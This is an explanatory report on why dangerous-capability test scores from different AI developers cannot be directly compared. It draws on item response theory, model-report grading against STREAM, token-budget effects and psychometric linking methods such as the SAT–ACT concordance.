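# Comparing AI hazard test results from developers who use different tasks

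## Why equal scores on different tests can mean different things

A dangerous capability test measures how far an artificial intelligence (AI) model could help someone cause serious harm, or could cause it on its own. Most such tests concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, or the automation of AI research. Companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI run them on new models and use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs. There is no standard test, so each developer chooses or writes its own task set, meaning the tasks or questions it gives a model. Two developers that both report a score of 73% may therefore have used tasks of quite different difficulty.

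According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, a capability becomes dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. An impressive skill doesn't always do this. For example, a model that explains uranium enrichment doesn't provide the centrifuges, so the danger depends on who is asking and what that person already has.

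*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes several kinds of test. The cheapest compare a new model's scores on standard question sets with those of an earlier model that the developer has already judged safe. Others test a single skill, such as laboratory technique, whose lack experts believe holds attackers back. The most elaborate ask novices to carry out a harmless stand-in for a whole attack, some with the model's help and some without. In this report, a hazard result is a score or finding from any of these tests.

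### Why the task sets differ

Developers design their safety policies around different attackers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) collects every description of an attacker in the safety policies of twelve developers as of April 2026. For CBRN harm, Amazon describes a person who is not a subject expert, while Microsoft considers both people with a general science education and people with doctorates in the field. For cyberattacks, the AI company Magic specifies a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker at all. These choices affect the test tasks. A test built around a novice must measure whether the model can guide a beginner through standard steps, while one built around an expert must measure whether the model adds anything to what a person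 with a doctorate can already do.

Developers' task sets also differ because some tests take more resources than others. Automated question sets run quickly but give limited insight, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, while studies with human participants probe more deeply but require specialists and time. Task sets also change over time. Once the best models score close to 100%, a task set no longer separates them, so developers write harder versions or look for new tasks. This makes it hard to compare a company's latest model with its older ones, as well as with other companies' models.

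Secrecy can also make scores harder to compare. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) favours cooperation on testing but warns that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. Zhang accepts that opacity may limit the spread of hazardous information, but adds that it hampers independent checks and comparison. General public benchmarks are a poor substitute because they contain few relevant questions. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) sorted the questions in a group of these benchmarks by the capabilities that matter under European Union AI rules, and found 31 on offensive cyber capability, 17 on CBRN and none on automated AI research. There are specialised public benchmarks, such as LAB-Bench, which has more than 2,400 questions on practical biology, but they test proxies for the harmful skill.

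### Who compares the results, and for what decision

Most published safety policies rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards. A developer compares models to decide whether a new one is near a threshold. Officials have begun to receive similar material from several companies at once, because California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act require developers to disclose how they manage risk. Government buyers may also want to compare models, and CSIS recommends that agencies require recurring tests of the advanced systems they buy.

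According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), some developers have warned that their tests could not rule out harmful biological, cyber or chemical capabilities in their models. Suppose another developer reports that its tests do rule them out. An official who reads both reports needs to know whether the second developer's model is weaker or its test was harder to pass, because only a weaker model would justify lighter safeguards.

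### Same procedure, same result, same meaning

Readers of two hazard results can easily run three different claims together.

One claim is that both teams followed the same procedure. This matters because elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, computing budget and fine-tuning that a tester uses to draw out a model's best performance, can change a score greatly. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an older example. On CyberSecEval 2, a public test of hacking skill, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software flaws known as buffer overflows. With better supporting software from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them in several attempts. Reporting standards exist largely to disclose such differences.

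A result is reproducible if a second team gets the same score by running the same model on the same tasks in the same way. Checking this requires access to the tasks, and preferably to the model's answer on each one. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) says that analyses of individual benchmark questions are hard to repeat because nobody releases question-level data consistently and on a large scale. Outsiders can seldom even try to reproduce the results of a private weapons test.

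Two tests are comparable if equal scores on them indicate equal ability. Tests can fail to be comparable even when both developers use identical prompts, tools and budgets and publish results that anyone could repeat exactly, because one set of tasks may be far harder than the other. Barnett and Thiergart observe that if a model answers 60% of a cybersecurity question set correctly, a tester can predict a similar score on further questions from that set. Predicting its score on tasks from anywhere else requires an assumption about how the two collections relate.

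### Ability, difficulty and the logit

Psychometrics, the study of educational and psychological measurement, has a compact way to write that assumption down. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that give the chance of success on a task from the test-taker's ability and the task's properties. One widely used version, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, trace to work by Birnbaum in 1968, describes each task with two numbers:

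P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the chance of success, θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability, and b is the task's difficulty, measured on the same scale as ability. The task's discrimination, a, determines how steeply the chance of success rises as ability passes the difficulty. When θ equals b, the exponent is zero and P is one half, so a task's difficulty is the ability at which a test-taker has an even chance of success.

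Rearranging the formula gives ln(P / (1 − P)) = a(θ − b), where the left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success, measured in logits. With a = 1, a model whose ability is one logit above a task's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, at odds of about 2.7 to 1. An advantage of two logits gives 88% and three gives 95%, while a model one logit below the difficulty succeeds 27% of the time. Higher discrimination makes the curve steeper, so the same one-logit advantage gives 88% if a = 2 but only 62% if a = 0.5.

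Percentages are simpler than item response theory (IRT), but Chen and colleagues argue that total scores suit cases where everyone takes the same items and become weak or useless where people take different ones. Researchers have also applied IRT to AI systems. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018), for example, treated AI systems as the examinees. IRT fits them imperfectly. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, a paper on what AI test scores assume, point out that IRT treats errors as random, whereas AI models fail systematically when a tester changes the wording or the context. They also stress that any score, even a plain average, is an inference about capability. These problems make two tests harder to compare, but the difficulty described below arises even if IRT describes both models perfectly.

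### Two models, two suites, one score

Suppose every task in two test suites has discrimination a = 1, but the tasks in suite A have difficulty b = 0 and those in suite B have difficulty b = 1. One developer tests model X, with ability θ = 1, on suite A, and another tests model Y, with ability θ = 2, on suite B. Both report 73%, because θ − b = 1 in each case. But Y's ability is one logit higher, so its odds of success on any task with a = 1 are about 2.7 times those of X.

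In practice, nobody can observe the abilities and difficulties. The developers have only the scores, which depend only on the difference θ − b. Adding a constant c to both Y's ability and B's difficulty leaves that difference unchanged, since (2 + c) − (1 + c) = 1, so every value of c fits the published results equally well. The table shows four values of c, and its last two columns give the scores the models would get on the suites they weren't run on.

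| Constant c | Y's ability | B's difficulty | Y on B (reported) | Y on A (not run) | X on B (not run) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | −1 | 73% | 50% | 88% |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 73% | 88% | 50% |
| +1 | 3 | 2 | 73% | 95% | 27% |

The reported column is the same for every value of c, but Y is weaker than the other model when c = −2, equal to it when c = −1, and stronger when c is 0 or more.

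More testing of the same kind, whether thousands of extra tasks in suite B or hundreds of repeat runs, would make the 73% more precise but would not narrow the possible values of c. Varying the difficulty of B's tasks would not help either, because the results would show how hard those tasks are relative to each other, but not relative to the tasks in A. If discrimination is also unknown, even the size of the unit is undetermined. Doubling Y's ability and B's difficulty while halving B's discrimination still gives a score of 73%, because 0.5 × (4 − 2) = 1.

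A complete account of procedure cannot settle the matter either. Both developers could publish identical prompts, tools, time limits, numbers of attempts and grading rules, and this would be consistent with every row of the table. Including the tasks themselves helps, because an expert can then read both suites and judge which is harder, or another team can run a model on both. But the comparison still depends on that judgement or extra run, which the published tasks only make possible.

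Psychometric software includes warnings about this problem. According to Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, when two groups of test-takers have no people or tasks in common, the program Facets reports one of infinitely many equally likely solutions, and only measures within the same group are directly comparable. A companion page, Winsteps' *Subsets and connection ambiguities in the data*, describes a workaround in which the analyst adds invented test-takers who succeed on alternate tasks in both tests. This amounts to assuming that the middle level of performance is the same in each group. Anyone who reads 73% on A and 73% on B as equal ability makes much the same assumption, usually without noticing. In the example, that assumption selects the row c = −1, which is wrong by one logit.

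Comparing published hazard results from different tasks can mislead readers about which model is more helpful. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) tabulates studies of uplift, which relates people's task scores with a model's help to scores without it. In a study of reconstructing a virus, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had an uplift of 1.82, slightly below the 1.97 of its successor, Claude Opus 4.5. In a study of drafting plans to acquire bioweapons, Opus 4 had an uplift of 2.5. A reader who saw only that 2.5 and Opus 4.5's 1.97 would conclude that the successor was less helpful. The problem is visible only because Opus 4 was in both studies. The table gives no sample sizes, so chance may explain part of the gaps.

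### What two tests have to share

Finding the constant offset between two tests' difficulty scales requires something that links the tests. The link can be a shared task. If both suites include a task of difficulty 0.5, model X succeeds on it 62% of the time and model Y 82%, which correspond to 0.5 and 1.5 logits and so show a gap of one logit between the models. A shared model can also link the tests. If X is run on suite B as well, it scores 50% where Y scored 73%, which is the same gap. A third option is an outside measure of difficulty, such as the time skilled people need for each task, provided that it tracks difficulty for AI models too.

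School testing uses the same few ways of linking two tests. *Educational Measurement* (2026), a reference work for the testing profession, lists three designs: have the same people take both tests, split people at random into groups of equal average ability, or give different groups some items in common. Because copies of an AI model are identical, splitting them at random between two test suites is equivalent to running the model on both.

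Different tests can score the same subject differently, as company ratings show. Zhang cites a finding that six agencies' ratings of firms' environmental, social and governance records correlate at only 0.38 to 0.71. This disagreement is visible because the agencies rate the same firms. When a developer runs a private task set only on its own models, there are no shared results that could reveal a similar disagreement with other developers' tests.

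A shared element is necessary, but it can introduce error. *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) reviews how to detect test items that are easier for one group than for another of equal ability. It proves the general form of the shift above and shows that one shared item removes the shift if that item is equally hard for both groups. If it is not, the calculation still produces a common scale, but the wrong one, and the error cannot be detected from the answers alone.

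The cases below start with reports on chemical and biological tests, to see how much full documentation settles. Next come attempts in schools and AI testing to supply the shared element through common test-takers, common tasks, reference models or human performance. Medicine and blood testing are included because researchers there have long had to relate results that share only a comparison treatment or a reference sample. The last case is about whether different tests at least place a model on the same side of a danger threshold.

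## What full documentation settles in reports on chemical and biological tests

Chemical and biological tests show how much documentation can settle, because researchers have written a detailed reporting standard for them and graded real reports against it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard, which draws on comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard applies to model reports, in which developers describe the safety testing of a new model.

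### What STREAM asks for, and what developers report

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. They cover the threat a test concerns, how the testers wrote and graded it, how they elicited the model's performance, what the model scored, what people or other models scored, and what the developer concluded. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum requirement and a full point for meeting its further requirements too. For elicitation, the minimum is a list of the prompting methods, sampling strategies and tools. A full point also requires the limits on running time or tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), the sampling settings and a detailed account of any fine-tuning. A developer may withhold dangerous details if it shares them with an independent body that vouches for them in the report.

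The grades measure only the quality of the reporting. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can meet the standard even if its tests are badly flawed, as long as an outside reader has enough information to notice. No criterion covers how one developer's test relates to another's. In one of STREAM's model answers, an imaginary developer places a sample question at the 54th percentile of difficulty among the questions in its own test. That helps a reader picture the test, but it doesn't show whether the whole test is harder than a competitor's.

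In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of them graded independently, and all three then settled disagreements together. They also invited each company to challenge its grades.

Of the 23 criteria in the summary, 16 were met at least partly by one or more reports, and eight were met in full. Individual tests were documented much less fully. OpenAI's account of ProtocolQA, a test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures, met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly, and its account of a set of long-form questions on biological risk met 8 of 22. In the other two reports, the best-documented tests met 11 of 23 (Anthropic) and 5 of 19 (Google DeepMind). None of the reports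 gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion.

These reports were among the most detailed of their time, so the average report was probably less detailed. Three reports from one season are weak evidence about 2026, though, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was improving. A newer example of detailed reporting is SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, on an OpenAI model. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests models for developers, has put all its scores and a full description of its method on its website. Other organisations are working on testing practice. The US standards agency, NIST, took comments until March 2026 on draft practices for automated tests of language models. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has helped convene a working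 group of biological testers from China, the EU, Britain and the United States.

### Corrections that a reader could make

If these efforts succeed and every developer earns full marks on every criterion, a reader could use arithmetic to remove some differences between two reports.

The number of questions in a test shows how much of a score could be luck. Anthropic's Claude 4 report includes a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons. A model that answers 24 of 33 correctly scores 73%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 88%. With 300 questions, the same score would have a margin of about five points either way. Readers who know both the score and the number of questions can avoid treating a small gap between two models as real.

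A reader who knows the scoring rule can roughly correct for guessing. If each question has four options, a model that knows 64% of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest will score about 73%, because 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.25 = 0.73. The correction is rough because the wording of the options can tip a model towards the right one, as McCaslin and colleagues point out. Differences in partial credit are harder to correct for. If one developer gives a point for each correct step and another only for a complete procedure, a reader needs the graded answers to convert one score into the other.

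Adjusting a model's average score for a different number of attempts requires its success rate on each task. If a model has the same chance p of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. This formula applies to a single task, not to an average over many. A model with a 50% chance on every task would score 50% with one attempt and 97% with five. A model that always solves half the tasks and never solves the others would score 50% with either number of attempts. STREAM calls for summary statistics but doesn't require results for each task, so even a report that fully meets it may not contain the information needed for the adjustment.

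A human baseline, the score of people who took the same test, makes a model's percentage score easier to interpret. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications to Google DeepMind's chart for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the rest, which readers could not have seen from the original chart. On the virology test, however, the paper notes that the experts took a harder version than the model did, so the comparison favors Gemini.

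### When the difference is known but its size is not

Knowing how two set-ups differ may not be enough to compare their results, as the same virology test shows. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test measures how well models troubleshoot laboratory work. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer, and both o3 and an earlier model, o1, scored 59%. SecureBio later ran both models on its recommended version, in which the model must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

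With the change of format, o3's score fell 15 points and o1's fell 24. A reader who knew both formats and both of o1's scores might have subtracted 24 points from o3's 59% and predicted 35%, which would have been nine points too low and would have hidden o3's improvement. OpenAI's version also had a slightly different set of questions, which may account for some of the gap, but a description would not have let a reader work out how much.

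In this case, the same models were tested on both versions. But when two developers use separate private tests, no model has been tested on both, and even full descriptions don't determine the tests' relative difficulty, as with models X and Y.

The tests may also cover different skills. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, compared what eight developers reported about their 2025 models. Anthropic tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could get round the screening of DNA orders, but no such test appears among OpenAI's tests of GPT-5. Anthropic ran no chemical tests, while xAI gave Grok 4 a set of chemistry questions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all used some form of the virology test, but Google DeepMind chose a single-answer version and xAI a text-only one. Models with high overall scores on different suites may therefore be good at different things. Readers can see these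 differences in the documentation, but they still have to decide how much weight to give skill at chemistry relative to skill at virology.

### Why a computing budget cannot be subtracted

It is also hard to know how close each developer came to its model's best performance. STREAM's sample answer on elicitation describes six full-time researchers working for eight weeks. Such figures show a team's effort, but a skilled team may achieve more in one week than another does in eight. McCaslin and colleagues accept that outsiders can't easily verify that a developer has fully drawn out a model's abilities.

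A computing budget seems easier to deal with, because a developer can publish it as a single exact number. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied the budget's effect with the security company Irregular. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each organisation ran some of its private hacking tasks with unusually large budgets. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or steps by the model. They compared models from November 2025 with older ones.

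Recent models benefited from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow. When the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks for the first time. Success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. It might therefore seem possible to correct for a difference in budgets by counting the doublings between them, multiplying by the gain per doubling, and subtracting the result from the score with the larger budget.

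But the gain per doubling depends on the model, and the newer models gained more from extra tokens than the older ones did. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so this model would gain some 5.4 points from each. A model that gained only 2 points per doubling would go from 5% to about 14%. If a developer reports only the 5% result at 2 million tokens, a reader can't tell which correction to apply. If the test's capability threshold were 20%, only the first correction would put the model over it.

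AISI could not fully separate the model's contribution from that of the supporting software, and its samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely. The study also covered only hacking, and AISI notes that work by the testing organisation METR suggests the pattern may not hold for all software engineering tasks. There is no comparable evidence here for biology. If the effect of a budget varies by field as well as by model, readers have even less basis for a standard correction.

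More runs would solve the problem, and each need not be expensive. AISI's attempts with 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, although a reliable estimate requires many tasks and repeats. STREAM already asks developers to report any runs under alternative conditions. If a developer has tested its model at several token budgets, a reader can look up the model's score at the budget a competitor used. The extra testing removes one difference between the two reports.

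### Records of many results on the same test

Outside weapons testing, researchers have begun to collect results from many sources, which shows how often reports on the same test agree. In one old disagreement, Meta's model LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 in one report and 48.8 in another on MMLU, a set of general knowledge questions. The testers had used different harnesses, the software that gives a model questions and marks its answers. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, use this case to argue for a common record of how testers produced each score.

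Every Eval Ever is a shared file format with a public database. Each record identifies the tester, the model, the settings and what the score means, and an optional second file holds the model's answer to each question. Software converts the output of three widely used evaluation harnesses into this format. If a source omits a setting, the field stays blank rather than being filled with a default, and conflicting results are all kept. By May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 aggregate results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks.

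In *Evaluation Cards*, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) built a tool that uses such records to warn readers about missing or conflicting information. They applied it to 101,843 results from 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Its comparability signal requires at least two reported scores for the same model, benchmark and scoring metric. If the scores differ by more than 5%, the tool flags them and lists any settings that differ.

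The tool flagged 94 (52%) of the 181 cases in which more than one organisation had reported a score. Its threshold is the same for every benchmark and ignores sampling error, so some of these disagreements may be due to chance. Even so, two organisations' scores on the same test may not be interchangeable. Most results cannot be checked this way, because 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had scores from only one organisation.

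The records were also too sparse to explain many disagreements. Ghosh and colleagues found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. None of the results for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, included the limits on the run, which AISI showed to be important. Better reporting would fix these gaps, but it would not extend the comparability signal to two developers with different private tests, because the signal requires two scores from the same test.

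### Results for each task

Developers could go further and publish how the model did on every task. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that this should be the default whenever law and ethics allow. Testers already produce the data but usually discard them after calculating an average. An average can't show whether a model improved because it became more capable, because it had seen the questions in training, or because some answer keys were wrong. To show that such releases are practical, the paper presents OpenEval, a collection of more than 10.7 million answers by 444 models to over 160,000 questions.

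With task-level results, a reader could make several of the corrections above. They could convert scores from one attempt to five by applying the formula to each task, if the developer had made enough attempts to estimate each task's chance of success. They could also recalculate two models' scores using only the questions that both had answered. This would help with LAB-Bench, the public set of practical biology questions, because the Claude 4 report used four of its sections and the Gemini 2.5 Pro report used only three of those four. Claude 4's overall average would therefore include a section that Gemini was not tested on.

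Full documentation has smaller benefits for private weapons tests. Publishing the questions could spread dangerous knowledge and let future models train on the answers. A developer could instead publish only a code number for each question and whether the model answered it correctly. Readers could then study how much the results vary within the test, but they still couldn't link the test to another developer's without a shared task or model.

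### What no comparison can do without

Documentation is still necessary for every method of linking tests, because only the records can show that the shared task or model was the same in both. For instance, ProtocolQA appears in all three of the reports that Reed and colleagues graded, but OpenAI had changed it from multiple choice to open-ended answers, and said so clearly. Without that note, a reader might have treated it as a shared task, used it to link OpenAI's results to the others, and carried the error into every later comparison.

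Documentation can also show that a comparison is unreliable, which is often easier than showing that it is sound. When SecureBio tested a pre-release OpenAI model on molecular biology, the model scored 56.2% and refused no questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was more accurate on the questions it answered, but it refused more than half of the test. A model that answers 40% of a test and gets three-quarters of those questions right could score anywhere from 30% to 90% if it refused nothing. Readers who know the refusal rate can therefore see that these scores are not enough to rank the two models. If SecureBio had published only the accuracy on answered questions, Opus 4 would have looked like the stronger model.

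## Kinds of link between tests, and how the SAT and ACT were linked

Testers have related scores on one test to scores on another for about a century. Psychometricians call this linking, and its methods support very different conclusions. The usual ranking of these methods goes back to Mislevy's *Linking Educational Assessments* (1992) and Linn's *Linking Results of Distinct Assessments* (1993). Mislevy warned that statistical methods cannot make all tests comparable. Linn argued that the conclusions a link justifies depend on the tests and on how the analyst links them.

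### Five kinds of link

The definitions below mainly follow the National Research Council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999), a chapter from a US study of whether school tests could share a scale. Reliability is how much scores reflect real differences between test-takers rather than chance.

| Link | What the tests must share | Data needed | What a reader may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equating | One blueprint, similar difficulty, and the same reliability, testing conditions and purpose | The same people on both tests, equivalent groups, or common questions | Either score can replace the other |
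| Calibration | A common subject framework, though length and difficulty may differ | Usually common questions, answered by a large, representative group | Scores lie on one scale but may have different margins of error |
| Projection | Enough correlation to make a prediction useful | The same people on both tests | A best guess at the other score, in one direction only |
| Statistical moderation | A broad subject | Each test's score distribution, even from dissimilar groups | Very general comparisons of standing |
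| Social moderation | A standard that judges can apply to both | Judges' ratings of performances | Performances on both tests meet roughly the same standard |

Equating is routine for successive editions of one test, such as the US law school admission test. One early project, the Army Alpha intelligence test that the US Army used to select recruits during the First World War, needed no score adjustment. Its designers assigned questions to the different forms at random. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) recounts that they checked how hard the forms were and treated raw scores on the forms that passed as interchangeable.

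Calibration is suited to linking a short screening test with its full-length version. Putting both on one scale doesn't make the short test more precise, and the National Research Council warns that users may overlook the short test's larger margin of error.

Projection is harder to rank because it places few demands on the tests, which need not measure the same thing, but requires the same people to take both. Moderation doesn't require anyone to take both tests. Statistical moderation matches the score distributions of two groups, so an average scorer in one counts as equal to an average scorer in the other, while social moderation relies on judges.

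In 2006 the psychometricians Paul Holland and Neil Dorans regrouped the links as predicting (which includes projection), scale aligning and equating. Scale aligning gives two tests' scores the same distribution in a chosen group of people. Equating uses the same arithmetic, but only for tests that meet strict conditions. Moses follows this scheme and avoids the word "calibration", which some writers use for linking tests from different school grades and others use for fitting IRT models.

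A conversion table therefore looks the same whether the tests are nearly identical or have little in common. An analyst could even align two columns of random numbers and get a normal-looking table that is useless for predicting one number from the other.

### The conditions for equating

Five conditions separate equating from weaker links:

- Both tests measure the same construct, meaning the same underlying knowledge or skill.
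- Both tests are equally reliable.
- The link is symmetric, so converting a score to the other test's scale and back returns the original score.
- The link is equitable, so test-takers at any level of ability have no reason to prefer one test.
- The link is the same in every population, so it doesn't matter which group of test-takers the analyst uses to calculate it.

Moses adds a sixth, equal conditions of measurement, which covers matters such as timing, instructions and scoring. Reliability should be high as well as equal. No real pair of tests is likely to meet every condition perfectly. Critics have called the list vague or impossible, but Moses defends it as a set of goals for people who build and run tests.

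The conditions depend on each other. For example, a link between tests that differ in reliability isn't equitable, even if each student's average score is the same on both. Suppose two tests have a pass mark of 70 and a student's true level is 60 on both. Chance errors follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 5 points on the first test and 10 on the second. The student passes the first test about 2% of the time and the second about 16%. Students whose true level is below the pass mark have a better chance on the less reliable test, while those above it have a better chance on the more reliable one.

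### Aligning scores and predicting them

The simplest way to align two tests is linear linking, which matches their means and standard deviations:

y = μY + (σY / σX)(x − μX)

Here x is a score on test X, y is the matching score on test Y, and μ (mu) and σ (sigma) are each test's mean and standard deviation. Suppose a group that takes both tests averages 50 on X, with a standard deviation of 10, and 60 on Y, with a standard deviation of 20. A score of 65 on X then matches 60 + 2 × 15 = 90 on Y. Converting 90 back gives 50 + 0.5 × 30 = 65, so the link is symmetric.

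Equipercentile linking matches ranks instead:

y = G⁻¹(F(x))

F(x) is the percentage of the group that scores x or lower on test X. G is the same function for test Y, and G⁻¹ converts a percentage back to a score on Y. If 90% of the group scores 63 or lower on X and 90% scores 80 or lower on Y, then 63 matches 80. The linear formula would give 86, because it uses only the mean and the spread and does not account for any bunching of Y's scores near the top. When the two distributions have the same shape, both methods give the same result.

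Projection uses regression, which adds the correlation between the tests, ρ (rho):

predicted y = μY + ρ(σY / σX)(x − μX)

If ρ is 0.8, a score of 65 on X predicts 60 + 0.8 × 2 × 15 = 84 on Y. But a score of 84 on Y predicts only 50 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 24 = 59.6 on X, so the prediction is not symmetric. A high score on X is usually due partly to luck, or to skills that Y doesn't test, so the best guess for Y is closer to average. The same is true of a high score on Y, so predictions in both directions move towards the average unless the correlation is perfect.

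A college should use 84 to predict how a student would do on test Y and, if the distributions have the same shape, 90 to set equally selective cut-offs on the two tests.

The two answers differ more as the correlation falls. Dorans argued that analysts should combine statistical measures with a judgement about content when they decide whether two admission tests should be equated, scaled or used only for prediction. His rule of thumb is to align different tests only if their scores correlate at 0.866 or more. The error in a regression prediction is √(1 − ρ²) times the error from guessing the average for everyone, and this factor is 0.5 at a correlation of 0.866. At a correlation of 0.8 it is 0.6, so under the rule the tests in the example could be used for predictions but not for an aligned table. Tests of the same school subject can also fall below the threshold. When Virginia changed its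 school tests in 1997, the old and new eighth-grade mathematics tests correlated at 0.81.

### The 2018 concordance

US colleges use two rival admission tests, the SAT, run by the College Board, and the ACT, run by an organisation also called ACT. Some applicants submit SAT scores and others submit ACT scores, so colleges need a way to compare them. Tables called concordances allow this by aligning the scales of tests that have similar uses but different specifications.

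The College Board redesigned the SAT in 2016 and issued interim tables linking its scores to ACT scores without ACT's involvement. Roorda (2016), then ACT's chief executive, objected that the tables relied on a single sitting of the new test, in March. Students who take the test in autumn are more likely to be in their final year of school than those who take it in spring, and the first people to sit a redesigned test may be unusual. Roorda therefore wanted at least a full year of data. Although ACT was a competitor, the objection follows from the population condition, because a link calculated from unusual students may not suit typical ones.

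The two organisations then worked together for nine months on a replacement. ACT (2018) reports that the study used scores from nearly 600,000 students in the high school class of 2017 who took both tests.

Moses describes how analysts in such studies choose which scores to use for students who took a test more than once, and leave out students whose two tests were far apart in time. In 2018 they also weighted the data to account for the order in which students took the tests and to make the sample more like all the students who take each test, many of whom take only one. They then used equipercentile linking to match the SAT total with the sum of the ACT section scores, and used the result to derive the tables for the ACT's overall score.

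In the published tables, an SAT total of 1200 corresponds to an ACT score of 25, but an ACT score of 25 corresponds to an SAT total of 1210, with a range from 1200 to 1220. This small mismatch is due to rounding, because the ACT scale has fewer points and each one corresponds to several SAT scores.

The mathematics table shows why the analysts did not use a straight line. Between ACT scores of 18 and 22, each point corresponds to 10 SAT points, but the one point between 16 and 17 corresponds to 40. The College Board's *SAT and ACT Comparison* warns against converting averages, and this unevenness is another reason to follow that warning. If one student scores 16 on the ACT and another scores 22, their equivalent SAT scores are 430 and 540, which average 485. Converting their average ACT score of 19 gives 510.

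ACT states that the concordance tables "do not equate scores" and describes them as relating tests of "similar (but not identical) constructs". The College Board tells users to read matching scores as the same rank within a group of students who took the tests at about the same time. A student who scores 1200 on the SAT and another who scores 25 on the ACT therefore may not know the same things, and the converted score doesn't perfectly predict how either would do on the other test.

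A concordance also applies only to particular versions of the tests. The College Board's *Concordance* page lists separate studies that relate the later digital SAT to the paper version.

### Whether the link is the same for every group

The SAT and ACT also fail the population condition. According to Moses, an earlier concordance between the two tests differed for male and female students and for racial and ethnic groups. Much of this difference arose because mathematics made up 50% of the SAT score in that study but 25% of the ACT score. Suppose a group of students is one unit above average in mathematics and average in everything else. Its advantage is half a unit on the SAT and a quarter of a unit on the ACT. A link calculated from this group would pair SAT and ACT scores differently than a link calculated from students who were equally good at every subject.

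A larger sample can't solve this problem. With 600,000 students, the analyst can estimate the average link precisely, but that link may still be wrong for a particular group.

Dorans and Holland developed a measure of how much the link varies at a given score:

RMSD(x) = √(Σ w(g) [e(g, x) − e(x)]²) / σY

For each group g, w(g) is its share of the sample, e(g, x) is the converted score under the group's own link, and e(x) is the converted score under the overall link. Suppose σY is 200 points. If the sample has two equal groups, one with a link 20 points above the overall link and the other 20 points below it, the measure is 20 / 200 = 0.1. It is also about 0.1 if the link for a tenth of the sample is 60 points above the overall link and the link for everyone else is about 7 points below it. A single summary figure can therefore hide a large error for a small group. Moses reports that two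 other psychometricians, Michael Kolen and Robert Brennan, proposed further measures that compare groups directly.

Links between school tests can also differ between groups of students. A large US study of reading tests in the 1970s found that the links were reasonably similar for boys and girls but not for racial groups. In North Carolina, a link between state and national mathematics tests needed separate adjustments of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations for different ethnic groups. The National Research Council judged that link accurate enough for statewide results but not for predicting an individual student's score. Comparing AI models is closer to predicting an individual student's score, since an official usually wants to know about one model.

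### Where comparisons of hazard results fall in the ranking

Scores may be impossible to equate even when two developers use versions of the same public test. On the Virology Capabilities Test, OpenAI's o1 and o3 tied on the single-answer version but scored differently on the one SecureBio recommends, and no formula can convert one score into two different ones. Two models are too few to measure a correlation, but enough to show that the versions weren't interchangeable.

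Private suites with no shared tasks or models are further from equating. Their constructs may differ, as when one developer tests whether a model can evade DNA screening and another doesn't. Computing budgets and scoring rules may also differ, which would make the measurement conditions unequal. An analyst can ensure symmetry by choosing a reversible formula, but that formula may still be wrong. Nobody can check whether the link is the same for every model family, because no model has been run on both suites.

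Equity also fails if one suite is much shorter than the other. Suppose a developer will add safeguards if its model scores at least 50%, and the model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly. On a test of 33 questions, the length of one private test in Anthropic's Claude 4 report, the model would score below 50% about 12% of the time. On a test of 300 questions, this would almost never happen. A developer that hoped to avoid adding safeguards would therefore have a reason to prefer the shorter test.

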